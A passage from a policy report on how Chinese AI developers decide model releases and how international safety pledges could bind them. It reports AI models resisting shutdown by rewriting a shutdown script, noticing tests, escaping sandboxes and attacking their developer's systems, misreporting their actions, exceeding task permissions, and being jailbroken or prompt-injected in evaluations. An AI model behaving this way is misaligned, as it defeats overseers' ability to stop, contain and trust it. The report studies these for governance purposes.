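Concordia's summary gives the two rates but not the number of trials, so readers can't tell how precise the rates are. With 25 cases in each condition, the model would have rewritten the script ten times without guardrails and three times with them, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 50 percentage points. With 250 cases in each, the range would shrink to roughly 21 to 35 points.

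Concordia AI also found that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, particularly on the shutdown benchmark, and advises caution for that reason. A model that detects a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the shutdown as a puzzle and rewrite a script that it would leave alone in real work.

Other findings matter more for the cyberattack example. The model could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. When testers tried to get around its refusals and adapted their attempts as they went, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails then raised the scores by 18 to 47 points.

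Concordia nonetheless concluded that V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the strongest open-weight models in all five areas. Under the policy DeepSeek published a week later, that would put the model in the lowest tier, so its weights would not need the ethics committee's approval. A model can therefore resist shutdown in 40% of test cases and still get the lightest review if a competitor's model is more capable.

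Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The two agreed the fee in advance, and it did not depend on the outcome. Concordia worked through the programming interface, so it saw the model's answers but not its inner workings. These are good terms for a commissioned test, although an evaluator that hopes for more work from a client always has some reason to be lenient. Concordia's decision to publish the 40% figure suggests that it was not very lenient here.

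The assessment came out more than three months after the release, too late to support a decision to withhold the weights. In October, Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had already reported on tests in which DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring. DeepSeek deserves credit for paying for a test that embarrassed it, but it should have done so before the release. If it had signed the same contract in June, its managers could have had the result before deciding whether to release the weights.

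### MiniMax weakens M4

MiniMax launched M4, a model with 2.74 trillion parameters, on 4 December 2026. The company calls it the most intelligent model it has trained. The public version lacks some abilities, which MiniMax plans to provide separately to a few "compliant domestic research institutions", according to Ma's *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (2026), in the state-run *Global Times*. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) calls the version these institutions will get a full "cyber edition".

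The test results that MiniMax reported are close to the bad result in the cyberattack example, and in some ways worse. During training and testing, M4 showed that it could:

- break modern encryption schemes that experts had reviewed and nobody had publicly broken before;
- find and repair many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code;
- combine several flaws to escape from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), gain higher privileges on an outside machine and attack MiniMax's own systems.

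MiniMax strengthened its internal security after the last finding, which was sensible because it still has the full version on its own machines.

MiniMax seems to have removed attack skills at least partly for safety, since a need to save scarce computing power wouldn't explain why it removed those skills in particular. A commercial motive is also possible, because MiniMax could later charge for the full edition, but the published terms don't mention a price.

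The restriction to *domestic* institutions is harder to explain on safety grounds. A vetted laboratory in Singapore could use the full model to repair software as well as one in Shanghai. The restriction makes more sense if MiniMax was thinking of the draft export rules, which restrict tools that find software flaws, or if it expected officials to object to foreign access.

There is no public sign of an order about M4 or an instruction to weaken it, but MiniMax had reason to be careful. In July, policy analysts were already warning that the government might soon change its approach to open-weight models, according to Shen (2026) in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*. The draft export rules followed in October, and MiniMax registered under them within days. Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that an account linked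 to the state broadcaster then said companies could continue their commercial work "as usual".

Ma presents the new limits as the companies' own initiative and quotes a Beijing professor who calls them "self-initiated". A state newspaper has an interest in presenting them that way. MiniMax, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot all reportedly announced restrictions at around the same time. There are two obvious explanations, and both could be true. The companies compete closely and learn from each other's work, so their models may have become dangerously capable at about the same time. Officials may also have spoken to all five companies.

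MiniMax has also withheld an entire model from public release. On 20 November it published research by an internal model, MIM, which found practical attacks on several experimental encryption schemes. TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) reported the work. MIM also solved 55 of the 94 unsolved problems in a public code-breaking challenge. MiniMax offers neither the weights nor an API, but qualified researchers can request access by email.

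However, MiniMax did publish the attack code. The risk is lower because the code targets schemes from competitions and research, not the standards that protect banks and websites. Publishing it also lets other researchers check the results. But MiniMax apparently decided by itself which code was safe to release.

Earlier in 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* outlined three ways China might handle a model with hacking skills like those of Anthropic's Mythos. A company could release it with hardly any intervention. It could give access first to ministries, then to trusted companies, and finally, in limited form, to consumers. Or the model could stay inside laboratories and ministries, with the public hearing only rumours. M4 falls somewhere between the first two, since the public got a weaker version at once and trusted institutions are to get the full one. MIM is closer to the third,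 although MiniMax disclosed it publicly.

M4 is good evidence that a Chinese company can find a danger before launch and narrow the release because of it, but weak evidence about who could have insisted on this. If a security engineer raised the alarm and a reluctant founder gave in, M4 would show that MiniMax's staff have real influence, but if the founder ordered the change, it would show only that this founder was willing. Cancelling the launch would also have been a far harder decision than narrowing it. The launch was never obviously in doubt, and MiniMax's shares rose by as much as 48% that day, according to Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026).

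The limit also may not last. Users might retrain the public version if they can download it, and MiniMax could offer the full edition more widely at any time unless the export rules or another order prevented it.

### Delays and limits on other grounds

Many restrictions that look like safety decisions have other causes. ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0, a video-generation model, in February 2026, during the lunar new year rush of Chinese model releases described in *China’s AI labs unleash new models and bubble tea* (2026). According to press reports at the time, ByteDance soon suspended a feature that could imitate people's voices from photographs of their faces, after a Chinese video blogger showed that it reproduced his voice without permission. ByteDance also promised stronger safeguards after Disney threatened legal action over its characters.

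These limits protected privacy and copyright, and both followed complaints from outside the company about a product that was already running. The Seedance case therefore shows that ByteDance can change a hosted service within days when it has a reason to, but not whether anyone at ByteDance could delay a model because of a test that only employees had seen.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API first and promised the full weights by 4 November 2026, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog. Moonshot does not appear to have given a safety reason for the delay. The reason was probably commercial, since for a few weeks nobody else could host the model and undercut Moonshot's price. The delay could still have helped safety, because outsiders could test the model while Moonshot could still withhold the weights. It would have counted as a safety measure if Moonshot had said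 which findings would make it postpone releasing the weights.

| Case | What the company held back | Likely ground | Known pressure beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M4 | Some attack skills, from the public version | Safety, perhaps also export rules | Draft export rules, but no known order |
| MiniMax MIM | The whole model | Safety, perhaps also commercial advantage | Draft export rules, but no known order |
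| ByteDance Seedance 2.0 | A voice feature, and later some copyrighted material | Privacy and copyright | Public criticism and a legal threat |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | The weights, for a limited time | Probably commercial | Draft export rules, but no known order |

Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have announced cuts to their models' hacking abilities. These cuts belong with M4, as measures against misuse. No public account of any of these cases names the person or committee that decided.

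### A cancelled model at OpenAI

The American company OpenAI went further that same autumn. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but dropped the model in late September because internal tests showed that it had become worse on two safety measures, according to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*. The model did not always report accurately what it had done. It also sometimes went beyond the task it had permission for and tried to use outside tools that could be unsafe.

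OpenAI confirmed the decision, so the public knows the planned date, the failed tests and the outcome. No Chinese case has all three on the public record. OpenAI also gave up the entire launch on the day its competitor Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, while MiniMax kept both its launch and the rise in its share price.

The comparison is a little unfair to MiniMax. M4 was dangerous because of particular skills, which the company could try to remove while still selling the rest of the model. OpenAI's model was meant to do long tasks with little supervision, and it failed on the behaviour those tasks require, so OpenAI could hardly have sold a version without the problem.

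When OpenAI's managers made the decision, they had a series of recent incidents to worry about as well as a test score. 吕 lists several, including an OpenAI agent that escaped its sandbox and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and another that entered Australian government systems without permission.

The decision also rested with OpenAI's own management. 吕 mentions no regulator, outside evaluator or other independent body with a vote. An OpenAI manager who wanted to ignore the tests would apparently have had to overcome opposition from colleagues and bad publicity. A manager at DeepSeek or MiniMax would face at least the opposition from colleagues. The case shows that a developer can give up a major launch after a bad internal test, but not that anyone could have forced it to.

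A Chinese company may have done the same thing without telling anyone. If Moonshot had cancelled a model in the summer because it was too good at writing attack code, outsiders would have seen only a slightly longer wait for its next model. The lack of a known Chinese case is weak evidence that none exists, especially since these companies have reasons to keep quiet.

### Independent ratings

Outside ratings of Chinese developers are low, although they mostly measure what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asks experts to grade AI companies on six subjects, including governance and accountability. In its December 2025 index, Z.ai and DeepSeek received an overall D and Alibaba a D-minus. The highest grade was Anthropic's C-plus. The grades are a year old and predate DeepSeek's release policy and the limits on M4.

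Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models gives companies one point for each item of information they disclose. In the center's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek earned four of the first fifteen points, which all concern training data rather than who approves a release. It got credit for explaining how it used data generated by its own models, but got no points on where it acquired the rest of the data or how it paid the people who prepared it.

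Government testers fill some gaps in what companies publish. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Its staff hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, and measured how often the model followed them while working as an agent. Z.ai had reported no results from tests of this kind. An American agency has an interest in finding fault with a Chinese model, but anyone with the weights can repeat the test.

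A company could improve its ratings without making it easier to halt a deployment. If DeepSeek publishes a model card with every release, as it has promised in its policy, its next models will probably join the small group with results available at launch, even if its committee approves every model it reviews. Refusing to approve a model would not improve the company's ratings.

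## Designing international safety commitments for Chinese companies

Chinese AI companies have already signed safety pledges, but the pledges do not require them to say who can stop a release or who can overrule that person. A foreign government relying on such a pledge would need to know both of these things, as well as whether the Chinese state would let the halt stand. A better pledge would name the body that decides, make its members hard to replace at short notice, and require the company to send it bad test results automatically.

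### What the two main pledges require

Chinese developers have signed two main sets of voluntary commitments. Zhipu (now Z.ai) was one of the sixteen original signatories to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Seventeen companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) in December 2024.

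| Question | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company set risk thresholds? | Yes, for severe risks, with examples of intolerable situations | It must define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Must it test before release? | Yes, and during training where appropriate | Yes, before each release or update |
| Must it name a decision-maker? | It must assign roles and responsibilities | It must designate a leader for AI safety |
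| Does it promise not to deploy? | Yes, "in the extreme", if it can't keep risks below its thresholds | No |
| Does the text mention open-source releases? | No | Yes, it asks for "appropriate" safety measures |
| What must it publish? | A safety framework by February 2025, and how it carries the framework out | Its safety measures, and the model's abilities and limits |
| Who gets confidential details? | Trusted bodies, including the home government, as appropriate | No similar clause |

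The promise not to deploy is the largest difference. However, each company sets and applies its own threshold, and it may change its approach if it publishes its reasons.

The Chinese text is slightly more specific about people than the Seoul text. Its signatories commit to having a leader responsible for AI safety, whereas Seoul signatories commit only to what the UK government summarised as accountable governance structures. But the Chinese commitment does not require that leader to have any power over releases. In the cyberattack example, a company could appoint a safety leader, publish the weights over that leader's objections and still keep this part of the pledge.

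Under the Seoul text, companies should also set their thresholds with input from their home governments where appropriate, a provision the text's critics may overlook. The text defines a company's home government by where the company is headquartered, so Z.ai's is the Chinese government.

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) suggests that the Chinese text may have avoided red lines because officials wanted to signal support for AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies. It also notes that MIIT guides the industry alliance. The alliance's working groups made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that later contributed to rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The Chinese pledge's wording is therefore weaker, but the pledge may be more likely to become law.

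Another problem is that some companies signed through a subsidiary or affiliate. ByteDance signed through its cloud business, Beijing Volcano Engine, and Tencent through a subsidiary in Shenzhen. DeepSeek's signatory appears to have been a Beijing research affiliate, not the Hangzhou company whose shares Liang controls. If a different company in the same group uploads the weights, it could say it never signed. Moonshot and StepFun were not among the seventeen signatories.

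According to Zhang and colleagues, the alliance's pledge was reissued in Shanghai in July 2025 with new wording on the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies joined. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was absent from this second round. The reported changes do not include a promise to withhold a dangerous model.

### What signatories have shown since

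The same AI Frontiers commentary, written after the Shanghai meeting, found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Companies elsewhere also had a mixed record. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve published frameworks, ten of them from the original sixteen signatories. Zhipu was one of the six signatories that had not published one.

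DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, but its December 2026 release policy comes closer to what they require than anything Z.ai or MiniMax appears to have published. MiniMax's decision to weaken M4 is consistent with its Seoul commitments, but outsiders cannot tell whether the commitments influenced the decision, because MiniMax has published no threshold that M4 could have crossed. Safety results are public for only 3.6% of Chinese models, so outsiders can seldom check whether companies have kept even their promise to test.

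Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. They scored only written commitments, so a company with good unwritten practices could score badly.

The twelve companies did relatively well on the criterion for go/no-go decisions, the rules for when a model may proceed to further development or release. Ten scored at least 50%, and six of those scored 75% because they had clear rules on who decides and on what basis. Scores were much lower for having a firm policy of pausing development when safeguards fall short. No company scored more than 50%, and eight scored 25% or less.

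A company can therefore describe its decision procedure well without obliging anyone to refuse. Other criteria in the study help to show whether a refusal would last:

- Does the company have a senior risk officer? Only Anthropic described one in any detail.
- Can the board reverse management's decision? OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean company, scored highest on board oversight because their boards can.
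- May outside evaluators publish their findings without interference? None of the twelve companies promised this.

The study did not cover any Chinese company. DeepSeek's policy would probably do fairly well on go/no-go decisions for open weights, since it names a committee that must approve their release. It would do badly on board oversight, which the published accounts do not mention.

### When a signature binds

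A company's signature is worth relying on only if the signer can halt a release and the state will let the halt stand.

A signer acting in good faith may still fail the first condition. An executive responsible for international policy could sign a pledge while a product manager who has never read it schedules a model upload. Liang's signature would be worth more because he can stop almost anything at DeepSeek, but he could also change his mind.

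China's main security laws give agencies no clear right to order a company to publish a model, but they do let agencies demand help in secret. A Chinese company could therefore keep a promise not to publish dangerous weights more easily than a promise that nobody will ever use them. The first promise is also easier to check, since anyone can see whether the company's own download page offers the weights. Negotiators should probably start with that promise, even though it doesn't cover internal or government use.

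### Pledges that name who decides

An ordinary company pledge is quick because it needs no treaty or new law. It fails if the wrong person or subsidiary signs, or if the company decides that keeping it is too burdensome. In most places, a company that breaks its pledge can expect little more than bad publicity. California's frontier AI law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

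A better pledge would name the deciding body and state who can overrule it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes that each AI developer publish a "governance map" showing who can stop a large training run, the release of a powerful model, or the use of AI agents outside a sealed test environment. For each power, the map would also show who can override the decision and which body must be told if they do.

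The paper sets a high standard for an acceptable answer. The company must give a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that someone else can check, and a stop that it has used or tested. If it has never done either, it must say so. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have an interest in the idea, but a company can publish the names without any special tool.

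DeepSeek could fill in part of the map today. It would list the ethics committee in the entry for publishing L3 weights. The entry for overrides would be more useful because DeepSeek would have to state whether Liang Wenfeng has that power or nobody does, which it has not yet done.

An accurate map can still miss how a company works. If Liang persuades the committee's chair before the vote, the map will show an independent approval. Rosenbacke and colleagues also acknowledge that a map shows outsiders where to apply pressure. In China, officials as well as investors might call a committee chair whose name is public. A company could reduce this risk by publishing the members' names but not their individual votes.

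### A public record of release decisions

Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose a decision register, which the company would fill in before it acts. Each entry would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether the company could still reverse it. The company would add the outcome later. An outside supervisor would read the full register, and the public would get a summary without the objectors' names.

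A register would have shown who decided to weaken M4. For example, an entry could have recorded that the original plan was to publish the full model, that the security team objected, and that a named executive decided to narrow the release.

The register should include approvals and required changes as well as refusals. For example, a company might report that its committee reviewed twelve models in a year, approved nine, required changes to two and refused one. Those figures would reveal little technical information but would be much more informative than a statement that the company takes safety seriously. If a company reported twelve approvals out of twelve every year, that would raise questions, though it might have fixed its models before the committee saw them.

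Chinese companies might resist publishing refusals, since doing so could alarm investors and regulators. They might accept a yearly summary more easily than an announcement after each decision, particularly if several companies published at the same time.

Secrecy causes a more serious conflict. Rosenbacke and colleagues want classification to cover a record's content but never its existence. A Chinese company that received a request from an intelligence agency might be unable to admit that a record exists. The register could still cover public releases, but it could not be relied on as a complete record of who has used a model.

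### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can tell foreign governments whether a company has reported its test results honestly. It needs access to the model before release, a version without guardrails, and the right to publish at least its conclusion. Its income should also not depend on pleasing the company.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a system modeled on bank supervision. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it, and the supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders. Under their proposal, AI companies would pay into a common fund, and evaluators would have a contractual right to stop certain actions. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI followed, but neither promised evaluators the power to stop anything.

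DeepSeek's contract with Concordia AI is a useful precedent because it gave DeepSeek no veto over the findings. On that point it went further than any of the twelve frameworks in the study by Stelling and colleagues. A pledge could require the same terms for every powerful model and require the test to be completed before release.

Choosing an evaluator that both sides trust would be hard. China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing bodies such as Shanghai AI Laboratory. As of 2025 it had no dedicated staff or budget, according to AI Frontiers. American restrictions are another obstacle. In March 2025 the US government put one of the network's members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on a trade blacklist, which probably discourages American researchers from working with it even where the law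 allows.

The two sides could exchange tests instead of models. An American institute would send a set of cyberattack tasks to a Chinese evaluator, which would run them in China and report only whether the model had crossed the agreed threshold. No weights or attack code would leave China. The American institute would have to trust the evaluator's report, but if the company later published the weights, the institute could run the same tasks itself and expose a false report fairly easily. A false report would be harder to expose if the company only hosted the model.

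Giving an outside body the power to stop a release would be a bigger step. That body would have to act before the weights are uploaded, because a supervisor inside the company can't control how others use the model once its weights are public. A Chinese developer would also be unlikely to give anyone this power, especially a foreign body, without official consent.

### Agreements between states

The American and Chinese governments could agree on a test that powerful models must pass, and each could then require it at home. China could add this requirement to either of two procedures it already has.

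The CAC could add tests for dangerous abilities to its filing requirements, with separate pass marks so that good answers on other subjects can't offset a bad cyberattack result. It would also have to extend those requirements to published weights. Alternatively, MIIT could tell ethics committees what level of ability calls for a refusal, and add the most capable models to the list for expert re-examination. This might need less new law, because the committees already have the legal power to suspend projects.

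Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers adopt policies that specify in advance what happens when a model crosses a threshold. They argue that such policies fit China's emergency system, which begins with prevention and early warning. In February 2025, China's national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention.

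A rule of this kind would constrain even a determined founder like Liang, who can't overrule the CAC. But the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so it has no equivalent filing procedure to offer in return. California and New York have their own AI laws, but these mainly require developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask why their companies should need a state permit if American companies don't.

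Foreign governments would also struggle to tell whether Beijing applied the rule evenly. Beijing could exempt a favoured company, and outsiders might find out only when dangerous weights appeared online. And since the current filing tests mostly cover content, American officials might worry about endorsing a system that also censors political speech. An agreement could avoid this by covering only the shared danger tests.

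### Notification of serious incidents

Telling another government about an incident is less demanding for both sides than letting it inspect a company. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they still have to decide what counts as one and how soon to report it.

Zhang and colleagues compare existing rules on incident reporting that could serve as starting points. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. California allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU code also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A similar provision would make it easier for a Chinese company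 to come forward. Chinese guidelines from September 2025 already sort generative AI incidents into four levels of severity.

Most of these rules cover harm that has happened or is about to, so the late test in the cyberattack example would probably trigger none of them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, calls for stronger sharing of incident reports across borders and treats sharing near misses as part of being prepared. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax contributed to the report. It does not represent their companies' positions, but their involvement suggests that the idea is acceptable in Chinese industry.

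The two governments could define a near miss as a test result above an agreed threshold, whether or not the company still plans a release. The company would report the result to the CAC, which would tell Washington that a model had reached the threshold for cyberattacks and that its developer had halted the release. The CAC wouldn't need to name the company or describe the attack method.

Notification could make a halt more durable, though it does not stop a release by itself. Once Beijing has told Washington about a halt, a company that quietly published the weights a month later would embarrass its own government. But each notification also gives a rival information about what Chinese models can do, so either government might stay silent about the models that matter most.

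### A sample clause

The clause below combines several of these designs. It is an illustration, not a text that any company or government has proposed.

> The company, and every company it controls, will test each new model without guardrails before release. Testers will send any result above the agreed threshold to the release committee within 24 hours. The threshold does not depend on other companies' models. Nobody may release a model above the threshold, as weights or as a public service, without the committee's written approval. If the committee does not respond, the release is refused. Nobody may override a refusal, and the committee may reconsider only after new tests. The company will publish the names of the committee's members and of whoever appoints them. Any change to the membership or to this clause takes effect 90 days after publication and does not apply to a model already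 under review. The company will publish the date and outcome of each decision within 30 days, but may withhold technical details. The company may withdraw from this clause by public notice without giving a reason, and the withdrawal takes effect 90 days after the notice.

#### DeepSeek

The Hangzhou company and Liang personally would both have to sign the commitment. DeepSeek already has a suitable committee but would have to replace its moving tiers with a fixed threshold. It might resist this because a competitor could then publish a stronger model while DeepSeek's stayed private.

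Suppose the committee refuses on Monday to release the code-writing model, and Liang wants it online a week later. Without the clause, Liang could probably appoint new members on Tuesday and hold another vote on Wednesday. The clause would make any new members wait 90 days and bar them from voting on this model at all. Liang could still ask for changes and new tests, which the clause is meant to encourage.

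Liang could also order the upload himself. The clause can't prevent this, but it leaves him no way to do it without openly breaking a public promise. That is a moderate deterrent for a founder who cares about DeepSeek's reputation.

DeepSeek could strengthen the clause by writing it into its articles of association. Liang controls enough votes to change the articles, so the articles would also have to require another shareholder's consent to any weakening of the clause. The state AI fund is the only other shareholder with votes of its own. The consent requirement would let the fund block a change despite its small stake, but would not let it order a release. However, the fund is meant to build up the industry, so it might agree to a change as soon as Liang asked.

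#### Tencent

At Tencent, the listed parent should sign, so the clause covers every subsidiary. The release committee could consist mainly of independent directors, with a technical adviser. Ma Huateng could not replace the directors on his own, so the delay in part 3 matters less there than at DeepSeek.

Part 1 matters more because, under the 24-hour rule, directors would learn of bad test results they might otherwise not hear about. Part 2 also makes a late board meeting delay the launch, if silence counts as refusal.

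The clause would fail at Tencent if rushed tests put a dangerous model below the threshold. An outside evaluator could repeat a sample of the tests, including some on models that Tencent had rated safe.

A company listed in Hong Kong may also have to disclose sooner than part 4 requires, because the law there obliges it to disclose information likely to move its share price materially. A refusal to release a flagship model could have a large effect on MiniMax's share price, while a single model might not affect Tencent's enough to require disclosure.

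Part 5 lets either company withdraw without explaining why, in case a state agency makes it impossible to keep the clause and the company has to keep that secret. Foreign governments would learn that they could no longer rely on the promise, but not whether the cause was an agency or a commercial decision. A company might still be afraid to withdraw if the timing made the reason obvious.

### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

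American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cites China's commerce ministry. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington later that month, and the two governments then announced the channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

The US and Chinese statements on AI cooperation, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House called the subject "Super Intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November". The Chinese statement called it "AI" and said the exchange would be "in November". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also gave November for the next round.

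US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 11 November that a new US-China AI dialogue had been launched, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. There appears to be no public agenda or result, and no sign that the two sides have discussed who decides on model releases inside companies.

China has also pursued a wider forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is to promote cooperation and global governance. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. Ma reports that its principles include upholding the UN Charter and keeping AI beneficial, safe and fair, but describes nothing that would oblige a company to halt a release. The organisation could still be useful if it hosted a shared register or agreed on common definitions of an incident.

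Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that the AI industry must slow the improvement of its most capable models. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. Amodei thought that the need to keep a lead over China limited how far democracies could slow down, and that stronger forms of global agreement were unlikely. On 6 December he said that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to a Reuters report relayed by Ma.

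Chinese commentators objected to this kind of argument. Liu Wei, the Beijing professor who had praised Chinese companies' own limits, told Ma that it turns safety into a tool and applies zero-sum logic to risks that everyone shares. Another expert in the article accused the argument's supporters of using security to justify technological blockades and protect a dominant position. The *Global Times* also published a commentary whose headline attributed Amodei's call to self-interest.

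The criticism has some merit, because a pause at today's level would preserve the American lead, which Amodei has openly treated as important. But a proposal can serve its author's interests and still reduce a real danger, and Liu accepts that growing abilities need constraints. If both sides did agree to slow down, each would need evidence that the other's companies could carry out a halt and keep it in place.

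### Whether state power weakens or strengthens a promise

Many American critics would say that a Chinese company's pledge is worthless because the state can override it, secretly if necessary. If Beijing decided that publishing a powerful model would serve the national interest, a committee at DeepSeek would probably not resist for long.

This objection is strongest against promises about secret use and weaker against a promise not to publish weights, because everyone would see a breach at once. Beijing might also want to halt a release of weights, since criminals could use them against Chinese targets, and the draft export rules suggest it is becoming more cautious about giving away some powerful technology.

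State authority could make a halt harder to reverse than a private promise would. Liang can quickly reverse a voluntary halt, but would need official permission to reverse one ordered by the CAC. If DeepSeek registered the sample clause with the CAC, and breaking it became a violation of the filing rules, a founder who broke it would face the regulator as well as bad publicity. No such rule exists, so the CAC would have to create one.

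A halt imposed by Chinese officials would bind the company but not the officials, who could lift it during a trade dispute or after an American company released a stronger model. A foreign government would therefore face the risk of Beijing changing its mind instead of a founder doing so. But other governments can negotiate with Beijing, and it has more to lose from breaking an international agreement than a start-up has from breaking a voluntary pledge.

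American companies can also revise the decisions that their promises depend on. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting the remaining risk, but the board can reverse them. Under the Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, the chief executive and a designated safety officer made the final decision. Anthropic later removed its promise to pause unilaterally and explained its reasons at length.

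Other changes came with less explanation. Between two versions of its framework in 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework once named three internal councils that could review safety decisions, but a later version refers only to an "appropriate governance function". A Chinese negotiator who read these frameworks could fairly ask American companies to sign the sample clause too, including the 90-day delay.
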